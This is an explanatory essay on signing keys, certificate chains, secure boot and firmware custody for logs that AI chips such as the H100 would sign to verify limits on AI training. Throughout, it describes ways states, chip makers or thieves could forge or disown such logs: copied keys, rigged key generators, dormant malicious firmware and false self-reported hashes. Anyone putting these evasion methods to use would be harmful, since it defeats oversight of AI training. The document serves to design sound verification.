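# Roots of trust and key custody for signed logs from AI chips

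## What a signed log from an AI chip is, and what its key proves

A signed log from an AI chip is a record of the chip's activity that the chip digitally signs, so that others can later check where the record came from. The idea comes from research on how governments could verify compliance with rules about AI training. States that agree to limit large training runs need a way to check whether a company or another government has kept to the agreement. Training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the chips are an obvious place to look for evidence.

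The Prover is the state or company that runs the computation, and it physically holds the chips. The Verifier is the state or body that checks the Prover's claims, often from far away. Because the two do not trust each other, a plain report is not enough. The Verifier's confidence in a signed log depends heavily on one secret number inside the chip and on who else might know it.

### The cryptographic parts

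A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of bits, 256 in one common version. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash. Someone can therefore hand over the hash of a file without revealing the file, and has no known practical way to substitute a different file later. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The private key, here called the signing key, stays secret, while the public key can go to anyone. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, the signer usually hashes the message, then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can verify the signature. The recipient can also show a third party that the signer signed the message, a property known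 as non-repudiation. All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and NIST warns that following the standard does not by itself make a product secure.

A public key is a number that does not by itself identify a device. A certificate links the two. It is a signed statement, from an organisation known as a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. On a logging chip, the firmware, which is the low-level software that runs the chip's internal controllers, would determine what goes into the record and when to sign it.

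### Shavit's logging scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines these parts into a scheme for checking training runs. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are stored in the chips' memory during the run. A large model has so many weights that each chip holds only a slice. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip, sends a copy of its slice to the Prover's own storage and computes the hash. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

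The hash can then stay on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, until an inspector reads it. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. The signing key matters more in the second case. An inspector who has the chip can compare its serial number and look for signs of tampering, but a remote Verifier has almost only the signature to rely on.

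A hash alone reveals nothing about the training that led to it, so the Prover must also keep a record of the training, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and a series of saved intermediate weights. When the Verifier asks about a logged hash, the Prover must produce a transcript that accounts for it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the check covers only some segments. For each one, it starts from the saved weights Wᵢ, trains for k steps on the recorded data, and tests whether the result W′ᵢ₊ₖ is close enough to the recorded weights, ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε. The tolerance ε allows for hardware noise, which makes even identical runs produce different weights. To protect the Prover's secrets, the check runs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and until then the Verifier holds only hashes of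 the transcript.

The Verifier would not have to inspect every chip. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, and the Prover owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips. By Shavit's calculation, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days of its end. A run of about 10²⁵ operations occupies fewer chips, so the same chance of catching it would require 771 inspections a year.

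The transcript check is unfinished. Researchers have found ways to fake transcripts that pass the earlier tests it builds on, and Shavit left a provably secure method to future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, still lists proof of training among those that need research and development. Even a secure transcript check would help a Verifier only if the Verifier could rely on the signature.

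### One log entry, field by field

An entry in such a log could look like this:

eₜ = (chip ID, t, time, hₜ, H(eₜ₋₁)), with signature σₜ = Sign(sk, eₜ)

Here t is a counter that goes up by one with each entry, hₜ is the hash of the weight snapshot, H is the hash function and sk is the chip's signing key. Each field blocks a particular kind of cheating and relies on something outside the formula.

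| Field | What it prevents | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| chip ID | Handing in one compliant chip's entries as the log of another | A certificate that ties the key to that chip |
| counter t | Leaving out an entry or slipping in an extra one | A hardware counter that cannot go down |
| time | Passing off an old entry as a recent one | A clock that the Prover cannot set |
| hₜ | Showing different weights when the Verifier asks | Firmware that hashes the right part of memory |
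| H(eₜ₋₁) | Altering an earlier entry while keeping the later ones | A later entry already in the Verifier's hands |
| σₜ | Writing entries without the key | Secrecy of sk |

The field H(eₜ₋₁) turns the log into a hash chain. If the Prover deletes entry 42, the numbering jumps from 41 to 43, and the hash of the previous entry stored in entry 43 doesn't match entry 41. *KNOX* (2026), a system for checking generative models against regulations, applies the same test to its own records and counts a gap in the sequence or a broken link to the previous entry as tampering.

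Cutting off the end of the log is easier. If the Prover deletes every entry from 42 on, entries 1 to 41 still form an unbroken chain. The Verifier will notice only if it can get the counter's current value from the chip or has kept its own receipts. The counter also has to survive a power cut, or the Prover could erase its latest value by cutting the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the last value to permanent memory.

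The chain alone gives no protection against someone who has the signing key. That person can write a new history from entry 1, with every number and link in order, and sign all of it. The Verifier can detect this if it already has a hash from the original log, because the new history will not reproduce that hash.

### Three claims behind a valid signature

The algorithm that checks a signature takes the public key, the entry and the signature and returns yes or no. A yes means that someone applied the private key, sk, to exactly this entry, on the standard assumption that nobody can forge a signature without that key. It does not establish that the entry is true or that this chip holds the only copy of the key. Even the link between the key and this chip rests on the certificate.

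A signature made with a copied key passes the same check as one made inside the chip, so the signature can't show whether the chip holds the only copy. That depends on the key's history, including the factory, every machine that ever handled the key and everyone who has had the chip on a laboratory bench. Keys have been copied from simpler devices. According to ElcomSoft's *Nikon Image Authentication System* (2011), the forensic software company's researchers extracted the image signing key from a Nikon camera and published forged photographs that passed Nikon's own authentication software. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the private key to exist only inside a protected area of the chip. They add that the designers of today's protected areas did not plan for an untrusted owner who is alone with the hardware, as a Prover may be.

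Whether a log entry is true depends on what reached the signing component. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a module that works correctly will still give untrustworthy output if its input was corrupt. Security chips often cannot collect the information they sign. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main standards body, gives the example of the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip used in ordinary computers, which collects no information itself and signs values that another component supplies.

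Nikon's Z6 III provides another example, in which no key was stolen. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack copied a picture file from a camera that had no signing feature onto the Z6 III's memory card, then merged it with a blank frame in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The Z6 III signed the composite as authentic. Horshack bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, as heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces.

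On an AI chip, the equivalent failure could be as simple as hashing the wrong memory. Different training programs keep the weights in different places, and Shavit lists finding them as a problem for the firmware. A hash of an idle region would be useless even with a valid signature. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes, even a correct hash authenticates only the saved weights and doesn't show how they were produced. The method for auditing commercial fine-tuning in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the stored records, and recomputes parts of the training to show that the work was honest.

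### The two harms of a copied key

A second copy of the signing key can hurt either the Prover or the Verifier. A Prover that has the copy can forge compliance. It could train a forbidden model on chips whose logging it has disabled, while an ordinary computer writes and signs logs for those chips using snapshot hashes from a small, permitted run. The transcript for the permitted run is genuine, so it will pass every test the Verifier applies to it, even though the chips named in the logs did not do that work.

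An outsider who has the copy of the key can forge a violation without training a forbidden model. A hash looks like random bits, so the outsider can put random bits in the snapshot field, copy the link from the latest genuine entry, sign the result, and send it to the Verifier. The Prover then has no transcript that can explain the entry. Shavit would treat a refusal to go through the verification steps as an indication of guilt, and an innocent Prover with nothing to show would look much the same as one who refuses.

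If the key could have been copied, a guilty Prover can disown a genuine entry by claiming that somebody stole the key. Non-repudiation fails as soon as a second copy is believable, whether or not one exists. Two different entries with the same chip ID and counter value would be good evidence that something had gone wrong, but they would not show which one came from the chip. An honest Prover thus has its own reason to want a key that nobody, including itself, can copy.

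### What chips sign today

Commercial AI chips already sign attestation reports, which are much narrower than a log. An attestation report states a device's identity and the firmware it has loaded. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how attestation works on the H100. The report contains data identifying the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Verification software compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values and follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate.

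NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that this check can return, which cover certificate status, driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No field records how many operations the chip has performed, which weights it held or what data it processed. For NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) likewise describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. A Verifier would need such a report to know that the approved logging firmware was in place, but the report does not record the chip's workloads.

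Some pieces of a log already exist. AI chips have performance counters for operations and memory accesses, but engineers added them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. *KNOX* bases its records on attestation. Software in a protected virtual machine creates a signing key at start-up, the hardware attests to that key, and the key then signs each record. The records are therefore only as trustworthy as the hardware key behind the attestation. Ansari considers building on commercial attestation a near-term prospect, but thinks that securing it against a state with physical access to the chips still requires research and development.

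How useful a signed log could be between rivals depends on three questions. The first is who holds the keys, from the factory onwards, and whether anyone could have kept a copy. The second is whether the chip's maker is a single point of failure, since every entry depends on its certificates, firmware and silicon, or whether a Verifier can get its evidence elsewhere. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the data centre's network connection. The third is whether a rival state could accept the result if the maker answers to the other side's government.

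## How a chip gets its signing key and who certifies it

A chip usually gets its signing key in the factory, and the company that sells the chip usually certifies that key. For the H100, NVIDIA controls both steps. A Verifier that relies on an H100's signature therefore has to trust that NVIDIA kept no copy of the chip's secret and issued certificates only for real chips. States could avoid depending on the certificates by keeping their own lists of public keys, but it is much harder to rule out that NVIDIA kept a copy of the secret.

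### The H100's keys and certificates

Gu and colleagues trace the H100's identity to a secret, the device identity key, stored in the chip's fuses. Fuses are tiny links in the circuit that nobody can restore once the factory blows them, so the key is permanent. Each chip has a different key, and only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, can read it.

The device identity key does not sign attestation reports. For those, the chip derives a second key pair, called the attestation key, by mixing its fused secret with hashes of some of its firmware. In simplified form:

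(private key, public key) = KeyGen(KDF(s, m))

Here s is the fused secret and m stands for the firmware hashes. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and other input into a random-looking number, and KeyGen turns that number into a key pair. If the measured firmware changes, the attestation key changes too. The chip then signs a certificate for the new public key with its device identity key, so NVIDIA does not have to issue one.

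Five certificates connect an attestation report to NVIDIA's root.

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the checking software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's own device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority | NVIDIA's driver, but the software substitutes its own copy |

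Without the substitution, an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root and a complete set of false certificates under it. The software then checks each signature and checks with an NVIDIA service that no certificate has been revoked before it requests the attestation report.

AMD's server processors have a similar design but differ in what certifies the attestation key. In the model in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (2024), the processor derives this key from the firmware version and a secret unique to the chip, and AMD's signing key certifies it directly. A maker that works this way needs the public key for every firmware version the chip might run. The chip can send each public key, or the maker can compute it from a copy of the chip's secret, so even an honest maker can have a practical reason to keep copies. On the H100, the chip certifies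 its own attestation key, so NVIDIA doesn't need a copy of the chip's secret for this purpose.

### What outsiders have observed and what they infer

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of this system. Gu and colleagues captured the five-certificate chain and the attestation reports by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and in nvTrust, its open-source attestation software. They had to infer much of what happens inside the chip, because the firmware is closed and nobody outside NVIDIA can observe the internal processors. To do so, they recorded the traffic between the software and the chip and compared it with NVIDIA's patents and technical overviews.

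Those sources do not fully agree on which processor handles attestation. An NVIDIA conference talk assigned it to the FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function as its designs evolved. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. They also link the device identity certificate to the permanent start-up code of a third processor, the GSP, although they report that only SEC2 can read the key.

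A cloud customer can accept that uncertainty, but a rival state has more reason to care because it wants to know which circuits could ever have read the key. It would also want to know where the secret came from. The word "fused" describes where the secret is stored, not whether the chip generated it or a machine in the factory supplied it.

In NVIDIA's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) briefly describe a key fused onto the GPU and a root of trust on the same piece of silicon, for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and the newer Blackwell chips. They acknowledge that an operator who has only started the machine is trusting the hardware vendors to have done "the right thing", and they present attestation as the way to confirm it. But attestation can't confirm that NVIDIA handled the key properly, because the evidence is a signature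 that depends on that key.

### Where NVIDIA keeps its certifying keys

Someone who stole the key that NVIDIA's provisioner authority uses could generate a key pair on a laptop, issue a certificate that identifies it as an H100, and sign logs for a chip that does not exist. The authority's certificates would then no longer prove that a log came from a real chip, even though no real chip's secret had leaked. Custody of the certifying keys therefore matters as much as the fuses do.

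NVIDIA's most specific public account of that custody covers the certificates for a different product, the Trusted Platform Module in a switch tray, which is a unit of networking hardware (NVIDIA, 2026). A service called ISS ORCA stores and manages the root key. The intermediate authority for these modules is at NVIDIA's headquarters, in a system called ISS DLM. The provisioning authorities below it certify the devices directly, with separate instances for the manufacturing facilities. The attestation key is at the bottom of this hierarchy, and its private half is in the module. The module also has an endorsement key, which is certified by the module's manufacturer, a separate company.

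This arrangement lets NVIDIA keep the root key outside the factory and use it rarely, while the factory has regular access to a separate key for certifying each device it provisions. If one factory's key leaks, NVIDIA can stop accepting certificates signed with it and keep the same root key, but legitimate devices from that factory would then need new certificates.

For another product, the VR NVL switch tray, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root, an intermediate authority for the tray, and third-level authorities numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. Each entry includes a hash of the certificate, called a fingerprint. A Verifier can save the fingerprints and use them to detect a different certificate later presented under the same name.

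None of this establishes where NVIDIA keeps the keys that certify H100 GPUs. Similar custody is plausible because the provisioner authority has the same position in the H100's chain as the facility authorities have in the switch tray's, but this is an inference from one product to another.

NVIDIA does state that each attesting component in its GB200 NVL switch system holds the only copy of its private identity key. A Verifier would want the same assurance for a GPU, but this one comes from the company whose conduct is in question.

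A certificate authority usually sets binding rules on such matters in a certificate policy, which describes how it creates, guards and retires keys. NVIDIA lists certificate policies on the home page of NVIDIA Device Identity Services, its certificate system for devices. To be useful between rival states, a policy would have to specify who can use each facility's key, whether any factory machine ever handles a device's private key, what records that machine keeps, and who audits it. Even with a strict policy, someone would have to be in the factory to check whether the staff followed it.

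Whether a customer can add certificates from another authority also depends on the product. Some NVIDIA systems have external roots of trust, which are separate controllers that check firmware before the main chip runs it. On the controllers in its switch systems, NVIDIA supports only certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3 network processor keeps NVIDIA's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers load their own chains into others. NVIDIA offers the same on the ConnectX-9 network card.

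The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes specifications for data-centre hardware, is drafting a more general method in which a device can request certification of an identity key it already has. An outside authority could then issue a certificate and store it on the device. This would change who vouches for the key, but not who created it or who might have seen it when it was created.

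### Ways to create the secret

In **injection**, a machine in the factory generates the secret and writes it into the chip. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of security modules for cars, places this step either at wafer test, when the chips are still part of one silicon disc, or at the final stage of preparing the device. The process needs authenticated channels and traceable records so that nobody can make extra devices or clone keys. These precautions protect the maker from thieves and dishonest contractors, but they do much less for a customer who distrusts the maker, because whoever controls the machine can copy the secrets. Deleting the originals afterwards is good practice, but an outsider cannot confirm that every copy is gone.

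*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019), a proposal for exceptional access to locked devices, has the factory ask the device's secure processor for a new key pair. The processor generates the pair, keeps the private key in sealed storage and outputs only the public key. The maker signs the public key and sends the signature back to the device. O'Gara and colleagues consider this safer than creating the key outside the chip, copying it in and deleting the original. If the chip works as described, the private key never passes through the factory's equipment.

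The final steps look alike whether the key is generated inside the chip or outside it. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes them in general terms. A random number generator supplies the private key, an algorithm computes the public key from it, an authority signs the public key, and the factory writes the certificate into memory that can be written only once. A Verifier who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the random number generator was inside the chip.

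Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, asks whether a factory could create a root key that no party ever knows. Generating the key randomly on the chip comes close, but the chip has to store the key permanently, for example in fuses, which an attacker with a good enough microscope may be able to read. Bellemare therefore prefers to derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing irregularities into a number.

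One common type uses ordinary memory cells. At power-on, each cell settles to 0 or 1, and slight differences between its transistors make many cells tend toward the same value each time. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip, even among chips of the same design. Changes in temperature and voltage flip a small share of the bits, so the chip has to correct these errors before it can use the pattern as a key. It can then recreate the key at each start without storing it while the power is off.

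PUFs that accept a very large number of challenges have proved vulnerable to machine learning models that predict their responses. PUFs meant for key generation accept very few challenges and do not have this weakness. Manufacturers already use them widely, especially in small internet-connected devices. Bellemare still wants more research into their limits before anyone relies on them as a root of trust.

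Memory-cell PUFs also protect the key only until the chip needs it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the recreated secret travels through wires and registers, where an attacker with a fine probe or a laser may be able to read it. They, like O'Gara and colleagues, also discuss a PUF that uses irregularities in an enclosure around the electronics. Drilling through the enclosure would change the measurements and destroy the key. A memory-cell PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip in this way.

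| How the secret arises | Who could keep a copy | What would make a copy less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment injects it | Whoever runs or has compromised the equipment | Outside control of the equipment and its records |
| The chip generates it at random | A maker that rigged the generator or added a way to read the key; later, someone who reads the fuses | An open design, and checks that finished chips match it |
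| The chip derives it from irregularities | A maker that replaced the PUF or read its output; later, someone who probes the running chip | The same checks, plus proof that no test port exposes the response |

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Anyone who reads the output of a "physically unclonable" circuit can copy it, because the output is a number. The name means only that a factory can't build a second circuit with the same irregularities. If engineers can read the raw response through a test port while checking the chip, they can save it.

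A dishonest maker could know every chip's private key without reading it from the chip. It could keep a master secret K and secretly build its chips so that the supposedly random key of the chip with serial number i is F(K, i), where F is a pseudorandom function. Without K, nobody can feasibly tell F's outputs from random numbers, so an inspector who collected a million public keys would find no duplicates and no pattern. The maker could recompute any private key from K and the serial number, so it would not need to store a database that a search might uncover. This works whether the maker claims that the chip contains a random number generator or a PUF.

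Testing finished chips from the outside therefore catches only careless cheating, such as giving two chips the same key. What further evidence the Verifier needs depends on what it thinks the maker might do, and Bellemare contrasts two assumptions about this. Sanctum, an earlier research design for a secure processor, assumes that the maker may try to read the key but will build the chip as designed. Against such a maker, on-chip generation or a PUF is a real improvement, provided that the design leaves no way to read the secret out. Bellemare assumes that the maker may also alter the circuit, in which case the key is only as trustworthy as the evidence that the silicon matches the design.

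Rival states have good reason to make the harsher assumption, at least about each other's companies. They can ask those companies to generate the key on the chip, publish the design of the part that generates it, admit observers to the factory, and allow randomly chosen chips to be compared with the design. Together, these measures would make it harder and riskier to create a hidden copy of the key, but they would not prove that no copy exists.

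### Public keys recorded by the states themselves

A state that watches a device come off the production line can record the device's public key without relying on a certificate. O'Gara and colleagues already want every chip's public key in a registry, where a Verifier can check the chip's attestations against a record of ownership. The main question is then who keeps the registry.

In Petrie and Aarne's proposed design, chips with a built-in processor that checks compliance with agreed rules must look up one another's public keys before they can exchange encrypted data. The manufacturer would normally supply the table of keys, and NVIDIA already supports this for attestation checks on systems without an outside connection. For agreements between several states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, and that third parties check all the tables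 for consistency.

They give the idea only a footnote, so the procedure is still open. It could work like this:

1. Each state's observer connects a reader that the state built itself to a finished chip and sends a new random number.
2. The chip returns its public key and a signature on that number, which shows that the device at the other end can use the private key.
3. The observer records the serial number and the public key.
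4. At the end of the batch, each state publishes a hash of its table, and then the table.
5. Third parties compare the tables before the chips leave the factory.

The hashes come first so that no state can adjust its table after seeing another's. The order of step 5 also matters, because if one table gives a different key for chip 5,000, the comparison shows a conflict but not who caused it. The observers can read the chip again while it is still in the building. Once it is in a rival's data centre, they may be left with two incompatible records and a dispute over which is correct.

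Matching tables would stop the thief with the stolen provisioner key. The certificate for the imaginary H100 would still verify, but the chip's key would not be in anyone's table. The tables also protect the Prover from a Verifier trying to fabricate a violation. The Verifier might add a fictitious chip to its own table and sign a suspicious log entry with that chip's key, but the chip would be missing from the Prover's table and everyone else's.

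None of this requires the maker to accept other authorities' certificates, because a Verifier can ignore the certificate and look up the public key in its own table. NVIDIA's refusal to support outside certificates on its external roots of trust therefore doesn't prevent this. The table would also be small, taking up about 10 megabytes for 100,000 chips at roughly 100 bytes per chip for the serial number and key.

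The observers must be present for all of production, because chips that leave the factory unrecorded can still train models, even though they can't produce acceptable logs. The observers can't detect a rigged generator from the tables, since F(K, i) would look like any other key. If all the tables agree, the states know which public key belongs to which chip, but not whether anyone else has the private key.

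### Enrolling chips already in service

A registry that starts in the factory would come too late for the chips now in data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that the previous generation might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. By that estimate, chips with new built-in hardware would displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after the makers began the redesign. An agreement signed before then would have to cover many chips whose keys the makers created without foreign observers.

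Inspectors could enrol these chips where they are. On an H100, the obvious key to record is the public half of the device identity key, because that key stays the same when the measured firmware changes. The attestation key changes with the firmware, and the device identity key signs the certificate for each new one. Inspectors might also record the current attestation key so that any later change would alert them to different firmware, but they would then have to update the table after every approved release.

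The inspectors would need to bring their own host computer, because a GPU's responses normally pass through a driver on the Prover's machine, which could forward the inspectors' queries to a device somewhere else. They would disconnect the GPU from the Prover's network, query it from their own machine, record its key and serial number, and mark or seal the hardware. Checking 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight, at an assumed half an hour per server, would take 6,250 hours, or about eight weeks for twenty inspectors working 40 hours a week.

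They also have to know that the object in front of them is an H100. NVIDIA's certificate is useful evidence of this, but a state that distrusts it can rely on physical examination instead. After enrollment, the enrolled key identifies the chip, so neither NVIDIA nor a thief who steals one of its certifying keys can add chips to the list by issuing new certificates. The Verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the reference hashes it needs to judge the firmware.

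Enrolment does not protect against copies of the signing key that already exist, such as one in NVIDIA's files. The Prover may also have made copies, because it had the chip to itself for perhaps several years before the inspectors arrived.

The risk from a retained copy of the signing key depends on who is checking whom. If China were verifying an American company's H100s, it would have to consider that NVIDIA might help the company forge compliant logs. If the United States were verifying H100s in China, China would have to consider that someone with NVIDIA's copy might forge logs showing a violation. Either forgery would be possible even if the inspectors had enrolled every chip correctly.

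New firmware alone would not solve the problem. The H100 derives its attestation key from the fused secret s and the firmware hashes m. NVIDIA knows m because it writes the firmware, so anyone at NVIDIA with a copy of s could compute the attestation key for every future firmware version.

A new key would protect the chip against copies of the old secret, s, only if it did not depend on s. In principle, the chip could generate such a key at random while inspectors from both sides watched, and they could enrol its public half on the spot. The chip would need a trustworthy random number generator and protected memory to store the key. If it encrypted the new key with another key derived from s, anyone with a copy of s could decrypt it. The H100 also runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so NVIDIA would have to supply the code that creates the new key, and a maker that wanted a copy would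 have a second chance to take one.

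## Firmware signing: who can change what the chip records

A company that can sign a chip's firmware can falsify the chip's log without a copy of the chip's key. It can write and sign firmware that records false entries, and the chip will then sign those entries with its genuine key. For the H100, that company is NVIDIA. Whether a Verifier would detect this depends on what the chip checks when it starts and on who decides which firmware versions are acceptable.

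### How secure boot works

Secure boot is a series of signature checks that a chip carries out every time it starts. The first program, the boot ROM, is part of the silicon, so no update can change it. The chip also has a public key, pk, in permanent memory. The boot ROM reads the next program, P₁, and its signature, σ₁, and starts P₁ only if

Verify(pk, P₁, σ₁) = yes

P₁ then checks P₂ in the same way, P₂ checks P₃, and so on. The chip does not run a program that fails its check. Every later check therefore depends on the boot ROM and on the key in permanent memory.

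Gu and colleagues pieced together the H100's sequence from NVIDIA's driver code and a post by an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum:

1. Some boards have an external controller made by Microchip, which checks the firmware of the FSP, the first security processor to start. The FSP's own boot ROM checks the same firmware.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running on the host computer, places two more programs in the computer's ordinary memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first program, with its hash, public key and signature.
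3. The FSP copies the first program, checks the signature and lets the program run on the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU's resources.
4. That program copies the second one into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. SEC2, the processor that can read the device identity key, starts last.

The Prover owns the host computer and could alter the two programs before they reach the GPU, but the signature checks would detect this. NVIDIA normally ships both programs with its driver, so a routine driver update can change part of the GPU's firmware.

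The checks show that the holder of the signing key approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but they do not test what the program does.

### What the holder of the signing key can do

Makers often split signing authority into levels. *Automotive HSMs* describes an arrangement in which a carmaker's root key authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. Companies commonly keep the signing keys in dedicated security hardware, because anyone who gains control of them can send malicious firmware with valid signatures to a whole fleet. AI chips that rely on signed firmware carry the same risk.

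If a Prover were training a forbidden model, modified logging firmware could record hashes from a small, permitted run instead of hashes of the weights in the chip's memory, and the log would pass every check. A forger with a copied key could produce the same false log.

The malicious code could also stay dormant on most chips. A maker could ship the same firmware to every customer, with a few instructions that falsify entries only when a particular value is in memory. A Verifier that bought some of these chips and tested them would see accurate logs, unless its tests happened to put that value in memory.

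A thief with one chip's signing key can forge only that chip's log, but a thief with the firmware signing key can use one signed image to forge logs on every chip of the same model. Recording the chips' public keys does not prevent this, because an H100's device identity key automatically certifies the attestation key that comes with new firmware.

Someone still has to install the firmware, and the chips are in the Prover's building. An American company could install a false version that NVIDIA had signed for it, willingly or under a government order. If the United States were instead checking H100s in China, NVIDIA would have to hide the malicious code in a release that the Chinese operator chose to install, or somebody would have to break into the operator's machines. China could refuse new releases, but the firmware already on its chips also came from NVIDIA.

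### Reference measurements and who publishes them

A Verifier compares an attestation report with reference measurements, which are the hashes that approved firmware should produce. For the H100, the checking software downloads these measurements in signed lists called reference integrity manifests, selected by the driver and firmware versions in the report. According to Gu and colleagues, the software treats the GPU as not being in the expected state if even one measurement doesn't match.

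NVIDIA runs the manifest service, an attestation service, and the service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. A state that suspects NVIDIA would therefore be checking NVIDIA's firmware against NVIDIA's own list of good firmware.

The list still offers some protection. A thief who stole only the firmware-signing key could load malicious firmware, but its hash would not be in any manifest, and adding it would require the separate key that signs manifests. Comparing the firmware's hash with the list can also reveal that a maker has signed a special version for one customer and left it off the list.

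A dishonest maker can easily get around this by putting the malicious version on the list. It could list the version openly as an ordinary release with an unremarkable description, or send one Verifier a manifest that no one else receives. In both cases the measurement would match.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing the maker's list when the Verifier does not trust the chip's designer. The Prover and the Verifier would emulate an acceptable start-up together and record the resulting hashes as their reference values. They would run the emulation on hardware that does not reveal the Prover's private code. Both sides would need independent reasons to trust that hardware, and someone would still have to establish that the emulated firmware was trustworthy.

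### Open source, reproducible builds and a public list

A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. To learn what it does, reviewers want the source code, the form in which programmers write it. But the chip runs a file that a compiler produces from source code, so a maker could publish harmless source code and ship a file built from different code.

Reproducible builds close this gap. The maker arranges the build so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file, bit for bit. The Verifier compiles the source itself and checks that

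H(its own build) = the hash in the attestation report

It does not need the maker's signing key, because it can compare the files without their signatures. The states also have to agree on the compiler, since a corrupted compiler could insert malicious code that is not in the source.

A public append-only list guards against secret releases. The maker enters the hash of every release, and the Verifier refuses logs from any firmware not on the list. The operator of the list can arrange the entries in a hash tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. With 1,024 releases, proving that one of them is on the list takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Removing or altering an entry would change the root. If the states regularly compare roots and check that each new list extends the previous one, they will catch an operator who shows different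 lists to different states.

With all of these in place, a maker that wanted to cheat would have to make its malicious source code permanently available to its rivals' analysts. Even for closed firmware, the list would preserve evidence that a state could examine years later.

| Malicious firmware | Maker's own list | Open source, reproducible builds and a public list |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs it, and its hash is not listed | Exposed | Exposed |
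| The maker lists it for one Verifier only | Accepted | Exposed when states compare lists |
| The maker ships a file that differs from the published source | Accepted | Exposed when someone rebuilds it |
| The maker hides a subtle flaw in the published source | Accepted | Exposed only if a reviewer finds the flaw |
| The firmware reports a false hash of itself | Accepted | Accepted |
| The Prover swaps the firmware after the check | Accepted | Accepted |

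Source code review can miss backdoors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards whose designs were public. They want rival states to review designs together and demand a reason for each choice, because it is easier to hide a backdoor than to justify the design choice that creates it.

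Less code is also much easier to review. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in a few recent years, even after decades of scrutiny. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system that only did verification could also be small, perhaps small enough for a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. This favours producing signed logs with a small program kept apart from the rest of the GPU's firmware. The H100, whose firmware is closed, is far from this design.

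#### False reports and later swaps

Malicious firmware can also report a false hash of itself. Baker and colleagues compare this to a corrupted compiler that hides its own malicious code. A program cannot change its recorded hash if the boot ROM computes that hash before starting the program and stores it where the program cannot write. But malicious code in the stage that collects and reports the hashes can report any value on the approved list. The H100 mixes firmware hashes into its attestation key, but this helps only if the component that does the mixing has not been compromised.

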